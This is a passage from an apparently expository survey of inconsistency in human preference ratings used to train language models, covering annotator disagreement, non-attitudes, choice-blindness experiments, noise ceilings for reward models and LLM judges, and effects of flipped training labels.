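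A rater's social group may not do much to explain disagreement either. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports that gender, race and political views are linked to judgments of toxic language. But demographic traits do not consistently explain who disagrees with whom on less socially charged tasks, such as rating sentiment or word similarity.

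### Error to remove or variation to keep

Researchers have long treated disagreement as error. Xu and Jurgens trace the standard method to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, which assumes that every item has one true label. The method first estimates the true labels from the votes, then uses them to estimate how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake. It recalculates the labels with more weight on reliable annotators and repeats the process until the labels stop changing. The method assigns a high error rate to an annotator who often dissents, whatever the reason.

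OpenAI followed similar reasoning in its summarization project, where it trained labelers to agree with its researchers and dismissed the weakest performers. Yet Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out labels from labelers with poor agreement did not improve their reward model. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still worth including. The researchers also argue that on more complex tasks, where people might disagree about what a model should do, the labelers should include members of the groups the model will affect.

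Perspectivism is the opposing view that many items have no single correct label and that a majority vote hides legitimate minority opinions. Xu and Jurgens credit Cabitza and colleagues with formalizing it in 2023, and describe a shift in the field toward predicting the full distribution of answers. Zhang and colleagues apply this view to preference data and object to reward modeling that treats dissenting choices as noise.

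Whether to remove a disagreement depends on what the label is for. If it records whether an answer is accurate, a dissenting rater may have the facts wrong, but if it records which answer people like, the dissent is part of the result. Knowing whether a rater's choices are stable does not settle the question. A rater who always picks the fluent answer with the wrong date for the Peace of Westphalia is making a stable mistake, while someone who slightly prefers the shorter of two good answers, and picks it 60% of the time, is inconsistent without being wrong.

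Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in a set of harm ratings varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate cluster of unreliable people. As in the two-week retest, removing bad raters would therefore only partly fix the problem.

Some models allow for both error and variation. *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (2016) estimates a common ranking, how each person consistently differs from it, and how much each person favors one position on the screen. It treats the differences from the common ranking as real differences in what people value, and the position bias as error. Even so, the paper calls one voter "adversarial" and recommends removing him because his ranking is largely the opposite of the majority's. He may have been sabotaging the survey or may have had unusual tastes. Retesting him would not show which, because he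 would repeat his choices in either case.

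## Whether a rating reports a preference the person already had

When a task requires people to score an answer, they usually will, even if they have no opinion about it. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many judgments used to train language models may come from people who had no opinion or formed one only while doing the task. Researchers who combine judgments, or tailor models to individual raters, assume that each person held a preference and that the task captured it. Ghafouri and colleagues want them to test both assumptions first.

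They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They expect preferences to be less stable on open-ended questions about values, such as whether an answer is harmful, politically neutral or emotionally supportive.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

The argument starts from a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave barely related answers. Many apparently had no opinion to report. Researchers call answers given without an opinion non-attitudes, and later work suggested that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the results.

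In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic described how people often build a preference while answering a question, out of whatever considerations come to mind. As a result, someone may choose A over B but give B the higher score when asked to rate them. People also respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. A preference built this way can reflect things the person cares about, but a different question might have brought other concerns to mind.

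These findings may not fully apply to chatbot ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that comparing two answers on a screen is sometimes more direct than stating an opinion on an abstract question.

One reply is that standard statistical models already allow for inconsistent choices. In random-utility models, such as Bradley-Terry, each answer has a value, but chance also affects which one a person chooses. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that these models often suit constructed preferences, but object that they don't separate weak preferences from non-attitudes, or from choices that depend on wording or screen position.

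The objection is weaker when people without a view choose at random, because the formula correctly gives both answers equal scores. The problem is serious when they share a habit, such as picking the longer answer. They then agree with each other and repeat their choices, so the formula scores the habit as a strong preference.

### Four kinds of rating

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four categories, each with its own warning sign and treatment.

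| Category | What the rating reflects | Sign | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | Extreme changes on material that gives no reason for them, such as a greeting | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot | Large differences between equivalent items, where several standards could apply | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
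| Measurement artifact | A misread answer or a misunderstood task | Illogical scores, such as a high score for an obvious malfunction | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The person's real values or tastes | Stability over time and across wordings; moderate changes if the view is still unsettled | Use it for training and preserve differences between people |

The first two categories can produce identical scores, so the researchers tell them apart by what the person was rating. One person scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. They classed erratic scores for a greeting as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain them.

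In the repeated PRISM ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, and none of those on subjective or value-laden material. They take this as support for their categories. But the type of material was one of the things they considered when choosing a category, so the pattern results partly from how they classified the inconsistencies.

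### Harm ratings of similar prompts

To test the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used existing harm ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people in the US rated how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to respond helpfully to each of 150 prompts. The scale ran from 0 (asking about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (asking how to traffic children). Everyone rated every prompt once, in random order.

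Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of prompts that they considered the same request in different words. People's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0.

| Topic of the two prompts | Average scores | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
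| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The researchers attribute the large differences to wording, but the averages suggest that the two more contentious pairs need different explanations. For the reactor prompts, people rated one version about 15 points more harmful on average. Either its wording sounded more alarming or people saw a real difference between the requests. For the app prompts, the averages were almost equal, so people who changed their score moved in both directions. If the wording mattered there, it affected different people in opposite ways.

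The prompts may also not have been equivalent. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. Some similar prompts may therefore have been written to differ in harm. Only one researcher on Ghafouri's team judged which pairs were equivalent.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody rated the same prompt twice. If a person's scores for an identical prompt varied with a standard deviation of about 15 points, around 17% of repeats would differ by more than 30 points. Repeating some prompts word for word would have shown how much of the 16.7% was ordinary variation.

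Ghafouri and colleagues also examined four pairs in which they thought one prompt was clearly more harmful. In 7.9% of cases, a person scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. One person gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. The researchers interpret such reversals as non-attitudes, though they acknowledge that this person may have misunderstood the scale.

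#### Could the raters have been careless?

Another reply is that inconsistent raters weren't paying attention. Li and colleagues hid three attention checks among the prompts, each telling people to give a score in a certain range, and excluded the 8 of 108 people who failed any of them. If everyone's attention lapsed equally often, people lapsed on about 2.5% of prompts, affecting about 5% of pairs. This could explain the large differences on the Goldman Sachs pair, but not the rates of 22% and 24% on the other two. The true lapse rate may be higher, because an attention check can stand out from ordinary prompts.

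The raters' scores averaged 92 for three obviously harmful prompts and 7 for three obviously harmless ones. This fits the view that people have firm opinions when the difference is large, but it doesn't show that each person would give the same score again.

The same dataset offers some evidence of lasting views on less obvious cases. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's scores for 100 prompts and had it predict that person's scores for the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 when it was given the group's average scores instead. If people had answered at random, their own scores would not have helped. Part of the gain may come from how high or low each person tends to score, but that is also a stable difference between people.

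### Whether inconsistent raters are more lenient

Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistent raters judged the prompts less harmful. Raters' inconsistency had a correlation of −0.65 with their average harm score, and the more consistent half scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the combined ratings toward leniency.

Their measure of inconsistency, however, does not come from repeated ratings. Three language models sorted the prompts into harm themes, such as child harm and privacy. For each person and each theme with at least five prompts, the researchers then calculated:

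inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the person's scores

The ratio is near 0 when a person gave similar scores to every prompt in the theme, and near 1 when their scores varied as much within the theme as across random prompts. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harm. A person who gives 10 to a question about protecting children online and 95 to a request for help deceiving a child is making a sensible distinction, but the difference between those scores raises the ratio. Someone who judges each request on its own danger can therefore look less consistent than someone who scores by topic.

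#### Room at the top of the scale

The limits of the scale may also explain part of the correlation. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary, so strict raters will tend to look consistent. The ratio in the appendices partly corrects for this, because it divides each person's variance within a theme by the variance of their own scores. If strictness reduced both variances by the same proportion, its effect would cancel out.

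Strictness doesn't squeeze all themes equally, though. Suppose a strict rater makes the same judgments as a lenient one but adds 30 points to every score, up to the maximum of 100:

| | Dangerous theme | Mild theme |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 |
| Strict rater | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 |

With one theme of each kind, the average ratio is nearly the same for the lenient rater (0.27) and the strict one (0.26). With three dangerous themes and one mild theme, it is 0.36 for the lenient rater and 0.22 for the strict one, so the strict rater looks much more consistent even though both made the same judgments.

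The scale could therefore produce some of the −0.65 correlation, depending on the mix of themes. Ghafouri and colleagues could check this by recalculating the correlation for themes where few people's scores came near either end of the scale, but they don't report doing so.

#### The flipped harm labels

Ghafouri and colleagues also state that removing the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. To test this, they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half.

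The 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two results, since 28 of 150 is 18.67%. If so, removing the less consistent half changed only 17 verdicts, or 11%. Some of these changes would be expected because the remaining raters gave higher scores, which pushed more prompts past 50. Removing half the raters at random would probably also have changed some close verdicts. The changes also don't show which verdicts were better, and the researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

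### Secretly swapped choices

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when their choice is misreported. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data. After some choices, participants saw a new page with one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked for a reason. For each participant, four of these pages showed the answer they had rejected.

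Participants did not object to 182 of 200 swaps (91%). Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people noticed 13% of swaps at the time.

One of Wu's participants had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. But most people did not clearly defend the substituted answer:

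| Content of the written reason | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the substituted answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

Language models did the initial sorting, so the exact counts are uncertain. Still, among undetected swaps where the reason was specific enough to trace, people described their original choice more often than the substitute. Nine participants noticed swaps but didn't object during the task, and described them in a questionnaire afterward.

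In ordinary data collection, the system records the choice a person makes with both answers in view, and nobody swaps it afterward, so the experiment does not show that 91% of preference labels are wrong or unstable. Wu argues that people who notice a swap but stay silent still corrupt the training data. That would be true only if a company replaced the original choice with the swapped one that the rater did not dispute. Wu's separate experiments with reversed training labels test how such errors would affect a reward model, not whether raters make them.

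Missing a swap is also different from choosing differently when asked again. The second page did not show the answers side by side, so participants had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. They could have chosen for a good reason and then forgotten the wording. Many pairs may have contained similar answers, since participants matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Swaps between similar answers are probably easier to miss.

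In about a fifth of the swaps, people explained the merits of an answer they had rejected moments earlier. A convincing written explanation is therefore weak evidence that the person had that reason in mind when choosing.

A retest, which Wu leaves to future work, would show whether the swaps affected people's preferences. Participants could see both answers again a few days later. If they returned to their original choice as often on swapped pairs as on others, they had probably failed to notice the swap or to remember their choice. If they moved toward the substituted answer, the swap had changed their preference. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people's preferences between faces shifted in this way.

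### How to separate the explanations

A single experiment could test most of these explanations. People would judge a set of answer pairs, then judge them again a week or two later. The second time, some pairs would be unchanged, some would appear in the opposite order, and others would have reworded prompts. The set would also include pairs with an obvious winner.

| Explanation | Unchanged pairs | Changed order or wording | Obvious winners |
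|---|---|---|---|
| No preference, random choice | About half match | About half match | Most match |
| No preference, shared habit | Most match | Choices follow the habit, such as picking the left side | Most match |
| Preference constructed on the spot | Many match | Fewer match, because the change brings other concerns to mind | Most match |
| Weak but real preference | More than half match | No further drop | Most match |
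| Inattention | Some don't match | No further drop | Some don't match here either |

A weak preference is the hardest to distinguish from a mixture of firm preferences and random choices. The 68% match rate in the first section's example could arise if a person chose one answer with probability 0.8 on every pair, or if they were certain on 36% of pairs and guessed on the rest. A third judgment would not help, because all three would match on 52% of pairs in both cases. With four judgments, all would match on 41% of pairs in the first case and 44% in the second, a difference that only a large study could detect.

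A "no preference" option would cost less. It would let people who have no view say so, although others would use it to avoid a hard comparison.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest routinely running a smaller version of this experiment, repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items with at least 20 other items in between. In a project with 10,000 judgments at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to the $5,000 budget. For important datasets, they recommend adding reworded versions of 10% to 15% of items.

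They also propose using 15 to 20 repeats per person to identify unreliable raters, but that is too few to judge individuals fairly. Suppose a company excludes anyone who makes the same choice on 12 or fewer of 20 repeated questions. It would remove about 23% of people who make the same choice 70% of the time in the long run, and keep about 13% of those who choose at random. Background information would not help much either, because demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency in the harm ratings. Repeats work better for estimating the reliability of a whole dataset, or for finding types of question on which many people change their answers.

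## How accurately noisy ratings can be predicted

Researchers score reward models and LLM judges by how often they correctly predict which answer a person chose. If people's choices vary from one occasion to the next, no predictor can match all of them, so its accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy possible. For example, an accuracy of 73% is poor if the ceiling is 95% but close to the best possible if the ceiling is 75%.

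### The best possible predictor

If a rater picks answer A over answer B with probability 0.8, the best strategy is to predict A every time, which is right 80% of the time. A predictor that imitated the rater by guessing A 80% of the time would be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

In terms of the lean d, which runs from −1 to +1, the best predictor's accuracy on one pair is (1 + |d|)/2, where |d| is the lean without its sign. Averaging over all the pairs gives the ceiling:

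ceiling = (1 + mean of |d|)/2

Researchers rarely know the lean on each pair, but they often know how often two judgments agree. If A is that agreement rate, the match formula from the first section gives:

mean of d² = 2A − 1

This does not fix the mean of |d|, but it does limit it. Because |d| is never more than 1, squaring it cannot make it larger, so the mean of |d| is at least 2A − 1. The mean of any set of numbers is also no larger than the square root of the mean of their squares, so the mean of |d| is at most √(2A − 1). Putting both limits into the ceiling formula gives:

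A ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1))/2

| Agreement between two judgments | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 63% (Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers) | 63% | 75.5% |
| 68% (the three-day retest) | 68% | 80% |
| 73% (typical of two trained raters) | 73% | 84% |

For a given rate of agreement, the ceiling on prediction accuracy is lowest when raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. With 68% agreement, they would be unanimous on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. A perfect predictor would match all the ratings in the first group and half of those in the second, for an accuracy of 68%. The ceiling is highest when all the pairs are equally hard. Raters would then pick the favored answer 80% of the time on every pair, so a perfect predictor would be right 80% of the time. Real datasets mix easy and hard pairs, so their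 ceilings fall in between.

With ties or other extra options, the best predictor picks the most likely option on each item. If there are k options, the ceiling is still at least A, and the upper limit becomes:

ceiling ≤ (1 + √((k − 1)(kA − 1)))/k

In the MT-Bench study, two people agreed 63% of the time on the first turn when ties were included, so the highest possible accuracy in predicting one person's vote was between 63% and 78%.

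### Why agreement is not the ceiling

In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) report simulations in which a model agreed with an annotator more often than two annotators agreed with each other, contrary to a common claim that this is impossible. They also cite a 2017 study by Boguslav and Cohen that found many real systems doing the same. For choices between two answers, the claim is correct only if, for every pair, an annotator's choice is either certain or equally likely to go either way. Otherwise, the agreement rate between annotators is below the ceiling, because comparing two people involves two noisy judgments, while comparing a person with a steady predictor involves only one.

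Published reward models have scored above the agreement rate on preference data too. OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other on 72% of pairs of summaries in the training data, which puts the ceiling on prediction accuracy between 72% and 83%. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) report in *ULTRAFEEDBACK* that their reward model correctly predicted 74.0% of the choices in OpenAI's summary data, and that one of Meta's Llama 2 reward models predicted 75.5%. These results are consistent with the formula but not conclusive, because the test pairs may have been slightly easier than those behind the 72% figure.

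On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the same two models scored 71.0% and 72.0%, above the 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. This comparison is less informative because the formula assumes that both judgments come from the same group of people. Crowdworkers may have agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, which would have made their choices easier to predict than the 63% suggests.

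### Estimating the ceiling from a few ratings

Counting how often raters chose each pair's most popular answer overestimates the ceiling when there are few raters. Suppose three people choose between two answers by tossing coins. They all agree a quarter of the time and otherwise split two to one, so the more popular answer gets 75% of the votes on average, although the true ceiling is 50%.

In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) measured how much the choice of estimation method matters, using labels for the emotions expressed in short texts rather than preference judgments. The main dataset, GoEmotions, has an average of 3.41 annotators per text. With the labels grouped into seven classes, estimates of the lowest achievable error rate ranged from 25.8% to 39.1% depending on the method, which corresponds to an accuracy ceiling of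 61% to 74%. Also adjusting for careless labeling raised the top of that range to about 80%.

The same classifier could therefore appear well below the ceiling or already at it, depending on the method. Inoshita's estimates of how much of its error was unavoidable ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%. Inoshita accepts a claim only if it holds under the least favorable method and after allowing for the margin of error. The only claim that met this standard was that at least about 33% of the classifier's error was unavoidable.

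Inoshita also uses separate groups of annotators to estimate the ceiling and to score the classifier, because using the same labels for both can make a classifier look better than it is. Researchers could do the same with preference data. Four independent judgments per pair would also help narrow the range between the two limits, but only in a large study, because the two extreme patterns produce very similar results.

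### Predicting one person or any rater

The agreement rate to use in the formula depends on what information the predictor has about the rater. If a system models one person's tastes to predict that person's choices, its accuracy is limited by the person's test-retest agreement. A system with no information about who is rating can only predict what people in the group tend to choose, so its maximum accuracy depends on inter-rater agreement.

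If people's leans are stable, the ceiling for an unknown rater is never higher than the ceiling for a known person. For example, Ana and Ben always choose opposite answers, so a predictor that knows which of them is rating can be right every time, while one that does not know can do no better than 50%. In the earlier example, where people matched themselves on 80% of pairs and each other on 70%, the ceiling is between 80% and 89% for a known person and between 70% and 82% for an unknown rater.

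Most reward models receive only a prompt and two answers, so the inter-rater ceiling applies to them. A personalized model can exceed that ceiling by learning about the individual rater, but how far depends on the information it has about them. A few past ratings may not help much in predicting what someone will choose on a new topic.

### How close the memory-aware reward model came

The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of people's choices, which the researchers describe as "approaching the test-retest consistency of 73.9%". The small gap between these figures does not show that the model had nearly reached the maximum possible accuracy.

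The model compares the two answers on twelve features, including length, number of headings and whether their assumptions about the user are justified. It learns how much weight to give each feature from some participants' choices, then predicts the choices of others. The researchers tested it only on the 291 "much better" judgments. Always choosing the answer without stored facts would have been right 55.0% of the time, and GPT-5.2, as an LLM judge, was right 58.1% of the time.

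Retest agreement of 73.9% implies a ceiling on prediction accuracy between 73.9% and 84.6%, which is 1 to 12 percentage points above the model's accuracy. But the retest figure has a wide margin of error (roughly 60% to 84%), so the ceiling could be anywhere from 60% to 91%, and the model could already have reached it. The model's own accuracy also has a margin of error of about 5 points in either direction.

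The retest ceiling may also be the wrong one for this model. The model had access to facts about each participant but not to any of their choices, so it could not learn whether a participant disliked headings, for example. The relevant ceiling is the highest accuracy possible given a participant's question and stored facts but not their tastes, and it could be lower than the retest ceiling. The study provides no way to estimate it, because each participant judged answers to their own questions and nobody else judged the same pairs.

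Testing on "much better" judgments alone has the opposite effect. Suppose that when asked repeatedly about one pair, a person would choose as follows:

| Judgment | How often |
|---|---|
| A much better | 50% |
| A slightly better | 20% |
| B slightly better | 20% |
| B much better | 10% |

This person prefers A 70% of the time overall, but in 83% of their "much better" judgments (50 out of 60). A predictor tested only on those judgments could therefore be right 83% of the time. In a retest, however, the second judgment can be of any strength, so after a first judgment of "much better" the person would prefer the same answer again only 63% of the time. The formula would then give a ceiling of no more than 76%. This means a retest like the one in the memory study can understate how predictable strong judgments are.

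The model was also more accurate when it was more confident. It was right on 88.8% of pairs in the most confident quarter and 83.7% in the most confident half, and it must have been right on about 62% in the less confident half. Participants may have been nearly indifferent on those less confident pairs, or the twelve features may not have included whatever decided their choices.

Retesting the low-confidence pairs could help distinguish these explanations. If 62% is the ceiling for these pairs, participants should repeat between 53% and 62% of their choices. If they repeated 80%, the model would be missing something, although it might be something about the individual that no model could learn without more data on that person's choices.

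### How majority votes raise the ceiling

A majority vote is easier to predict than one person's choice, because some of the random variation cancels out. Let p be the probability that one rater picks the favored answer. If three people judge independently, most of them pick it with this probability:

majority of three = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term covers unanimous votes, and the second covers the three ways in which two people can outvote the third. For any odd number of voters k, the general formula is:

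majority of k = sum, over every j greater than k/2, of C(k, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ

Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of k. The best predictor still picks the favored answer, so this probability is its accuracy against the majority label.

| Chance that one rater picks the favored answer | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
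| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |

A reward model's score can therefore rise by 10 points just because the test set has three votes per pair instead of one, even though the model is no better at predicting what any one person will choose. Extra votes do not raise the score on pairs that divide the group evenly, whether its members choose at random or have firm but opposite preferences.

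#### Averaged scores

The reliability of averaged numerical scores follows from the Spearman-Brown formula, given earlier for the intraclass correlation. If an average has a reliability of R, no predictor can have a correlation with it higher than √R. If one person's scores have a reliability of 0.5, a perfect predictor would have a correlation of 0.71 with them. Averaging three people's scores raises the reliability to 0.75 and the highest possible correlation to 0.87. Averaging nine people's scores raises them to 0.90 and 0.95.

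As with pairwise comparisons, a predictor can agree with a rater more closely than another rater does. Two raters with a reliability of 0.5 have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, but a predictor could reach a correlation of up to 0.71 with either of them.

#### A check against OpenAI's labelers

We can test the majority formula on data from Stiennon and colleagues. Individual labelers agreed 72% of the time, both with each other and with the researchers. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers to 77%.

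If all the pairs were equally hard, 72% agreement would mean that each labeler picked the favored answer 83% of the time. By the formula, a majority of three would pick it 92% of the time. Someone else who picks it 83% of the time would match that majority when both pick the favored answer or both pick the other one:

0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 = 0.78

The predicted 78% is close to the observed 77%. If labelers had been certain about 44% of the pairs and guessed at random on the rest, the majority would have agreed with the researchers only 72% of the time, the same rate as a single labeler. The majority actually agreed 5 points more often than a single labeler, which suggests that on most pairs, labelers were neither certain nor guessing at random.

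It also narrows the range for the ceiling on predicting one labeler to between 80% and 83%, if the researchers leaned the same way as the labelers on each pair. The low end comes from a pattern that reproduces both the 72% and the 77%, in which labelers pick the favored answer 87% of the time on about 81% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. Even with a ceiling of 80%, the two reward models that scored 74.0% and 75.5% on OpenAI's summary data would have had at least 4 points to gain. This estimate is rough because Stiennon and colleagues give rounded figures and no margin of error for the gain.

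### When an LLM judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other

Suppose raters agree with each other 68% of the time, and each picks the group's favored answer 80% of the time. An LLM judge that always picks the favored answer will agree with each rater 80% of the time. This is more often than the raters agree with each other because the judge's choices don't vary randomly, even though it has no better idea than they do of what makes a good answer.

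In three studies, an LLM judge matched a group of people better than individual members did:

| Study | What the judge or person had to match | LLM judge | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Majority of three other judges | 68.6% | 60.3–63.3% |
| *HREF* | Majority of three people | 69.4% | 67.0% |
| *HumanAgencyBench* | Average score from other people | Alpha 0.583 | Alpha 0.320 |

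#### GPT-4 and three students

Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. Two students agreed with each other 56% of the time on average, and GPT-4 agreed with a single student 59.7% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the three students 68.6% of the time, which the researchers interpret as a sign that it reflects people's collective preferences better.

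Some of this rise would occur with any reasonable judge, because a majority vote is less noisy than a single vote. The students' agreement also rose when the researchers compared each one with a majority. But the students' figures are not quite comparable with GPT-4's. Each student's "other three judges" seem to have been the other two students and GPT-4, while GPT-4's were all people. The students' averages in the published table match the other figures only if GPT-4 counts as one of the judges.

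#### A rule that always picks the shorter answer

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison in *HREF*. They collected four human judgments for each of 1,752 pairs of answers, set aside each judgment in turn, and compared it with the majority of the other three. They compared the LLM judge's choices with the same majorities. The LLM judge agreed with the majority 69.4% of the time, and individual people agreed with it 67.0% of the time.

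The judge's lead is partly due to how the researchers built it. They divided the prompts into eleven types of task and, for each type, chose whichever of three methods had agreed best with people on these same pairs. Picking the highest of several noisy results tends to overstate how well the judge would agree with people on new data. The best single method, a Llama model that was also given an answer written by a person, scored 67.9%, less than a percentage point above the human figure. Plain GPT-4 scored 59.4%.

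Even a much simpler rule could match people's agreement on one type of task. On open questions such as "Do tomatoes contain MSG?", always choosing the shorter answer agreed with the majority 61.6% of the time, compared with 59.5% for people and 60.5% for the combined LLM judge. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. But matching people's agreement doesn't mean that a rule that only counts words judges answers as well as a person does. The rule did well because the raters often preferred shorter answers to these questions.

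If we ignore the few ties, 67.0% agreement between one person and a majority of three implies that the highest possible accuracy in predicting that majority is between 67% and 84%. An LLM judge could therefore score well above 69.4% just by predicting these raters' preferences more consistently than one person does.

#### The largest gap

For *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) had 468 crowdworkers score 900 chatbot answers on behaviors such as correcting misinformation and asking clarifying questions. Each answer received about five scores. Agreement between OpenAI's o3 model and the average human score, measured by alpha, was 0.583, compared with 0.320 between one crowdworker and the average of the others. The researchers see this as evidence that LLM judges compare well with crowdworkers.

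Random variation among the crowdworkers could account for the whole gap. If we treat alpha as a correlation, 0.320 implies that one person's scores had a reliability of about 0.20. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of about five people would have a reliability of 0.57. Predictions based only on the crowd's expected average scores could then reach a correlation of 0.75, well above o3's 0.583. This conversion is approximate because alpha also depends on differences in how high or low people score.

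Sturgeon and colleagues also read some of the answers on which o3 and the crowdworkers disagreed, and tended to side with o3. They suggest that the crowdworkers may have lacked knowledge or time. This is some evidence that o3 applied the scoring rules better, but the researchers had designed those rules, so an independent expert might not have agreed with o3.

#### Agreement and correctness

A judge can also match people by repeating their mistakes. Suppose 80% of raters prefer a fluent answer that gives the wrong date for the Peace of Westphalia. A judge that always picks the fluent answer agrees with 80% of them, while a historian who picks the correct answer agrees with 20%. Using the majority vote of more raters lowers the historian's score further, because the majority becomes more likely to choose the wrong answer.

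*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) notes that combined labels are not the truth, and treats a model's accuracy against them as a lower bound on its true accuracy. This may be reasonable when people's errors are unrelated to the model's, because random mistakes in the labels then make a good model look worse. The bound cannot hold when the model and the raters make the same mistakes, as in the Westphalia example, where the judge matches most of the labels but is always wrong.

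*Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) warns that a model that outperforms a simulated human may have learned the noise in the dataset instead of becoming better at the task. A model can learn errors that raters make consistently, although it can't predict truly random variation in new labels. Developers can also fit the random errors in a particular test set by repeatedly choosing the model version that scores best on it.

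Testing whether a judge is better than people requires a reference other than those people's choices. For questions involving math, code and logic, Cui and colleagues asked another expert to determine the correct answers. They counted how often their model beat its competitor, with a tie if both were right or both were wrong. Their model had 42.1% wins, 26.3% ties and 31.6% losses, which closely matched the students' majority verdicts. GPT-4's verdicts included too few ties and too many losses. Across the full set of 400 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the majority more often than individual students did, but on these questions the students' combined verdict was closer to the truth.

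## What rating noise does to trained models and model rankings

Inconsistency limits how well anyone can predict ratings, and it also affects the reward models and chatbot rankings that developers build from them. Random errors mostly weaken a correct result, but errors that raters share can make the result wrong.

### Training on flipped labels

Wu tested how wrong labels in the training data affect reward models, using HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. Wu reversed the labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of its 160,800 training comparisons and trained reward models on the altered data. The models were DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion. Wu then tested them on 8,552 comparisons with the original labels.

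With the original labels, DeBERTa's accuracy on the test pairs was about 67%.

| Training labels flipped | Accuracy lost by DeBERTa | Test pairs it now ordered differently |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | – |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

Wu also measured the reward margin, the average amount by which the chosen answer outscored the rejected one. The margin shrank faster than accuracy did, falling by half when 16% of labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma.

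The two measures differ because random flips weaken a preference without reversing it. If a share s of the labels is flipped, a lean of d becomes:

new lean = (1 − 2s) × d

When 10% of labels are flipped, a lean of 0.6 toward one answer shrinks to 0.48, but that answer stays ahead until half the labels are flipped. With enough data, a reward model could therefore keep every pair in the right order while its scores moved closer together. If its scores matched the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, the gap between two answers' scores would halve at about 15% flipped labels for very strong preferences and 25% for very weak ones. DeBERTa fits this range but Gemma does not, so either Gemma's scores did not follow the formula or the curve that Wu fitted to five flip rates is imprecise.

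A small loss of accuracy can hide larger changes. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but it reversed its ranking of the two answers in 11.3% of test pairs. It must therefore have gone from right to wrong on about 6.1% of pairs and from wrong to right on about 5.2%.

#### Flips on top of existing errors

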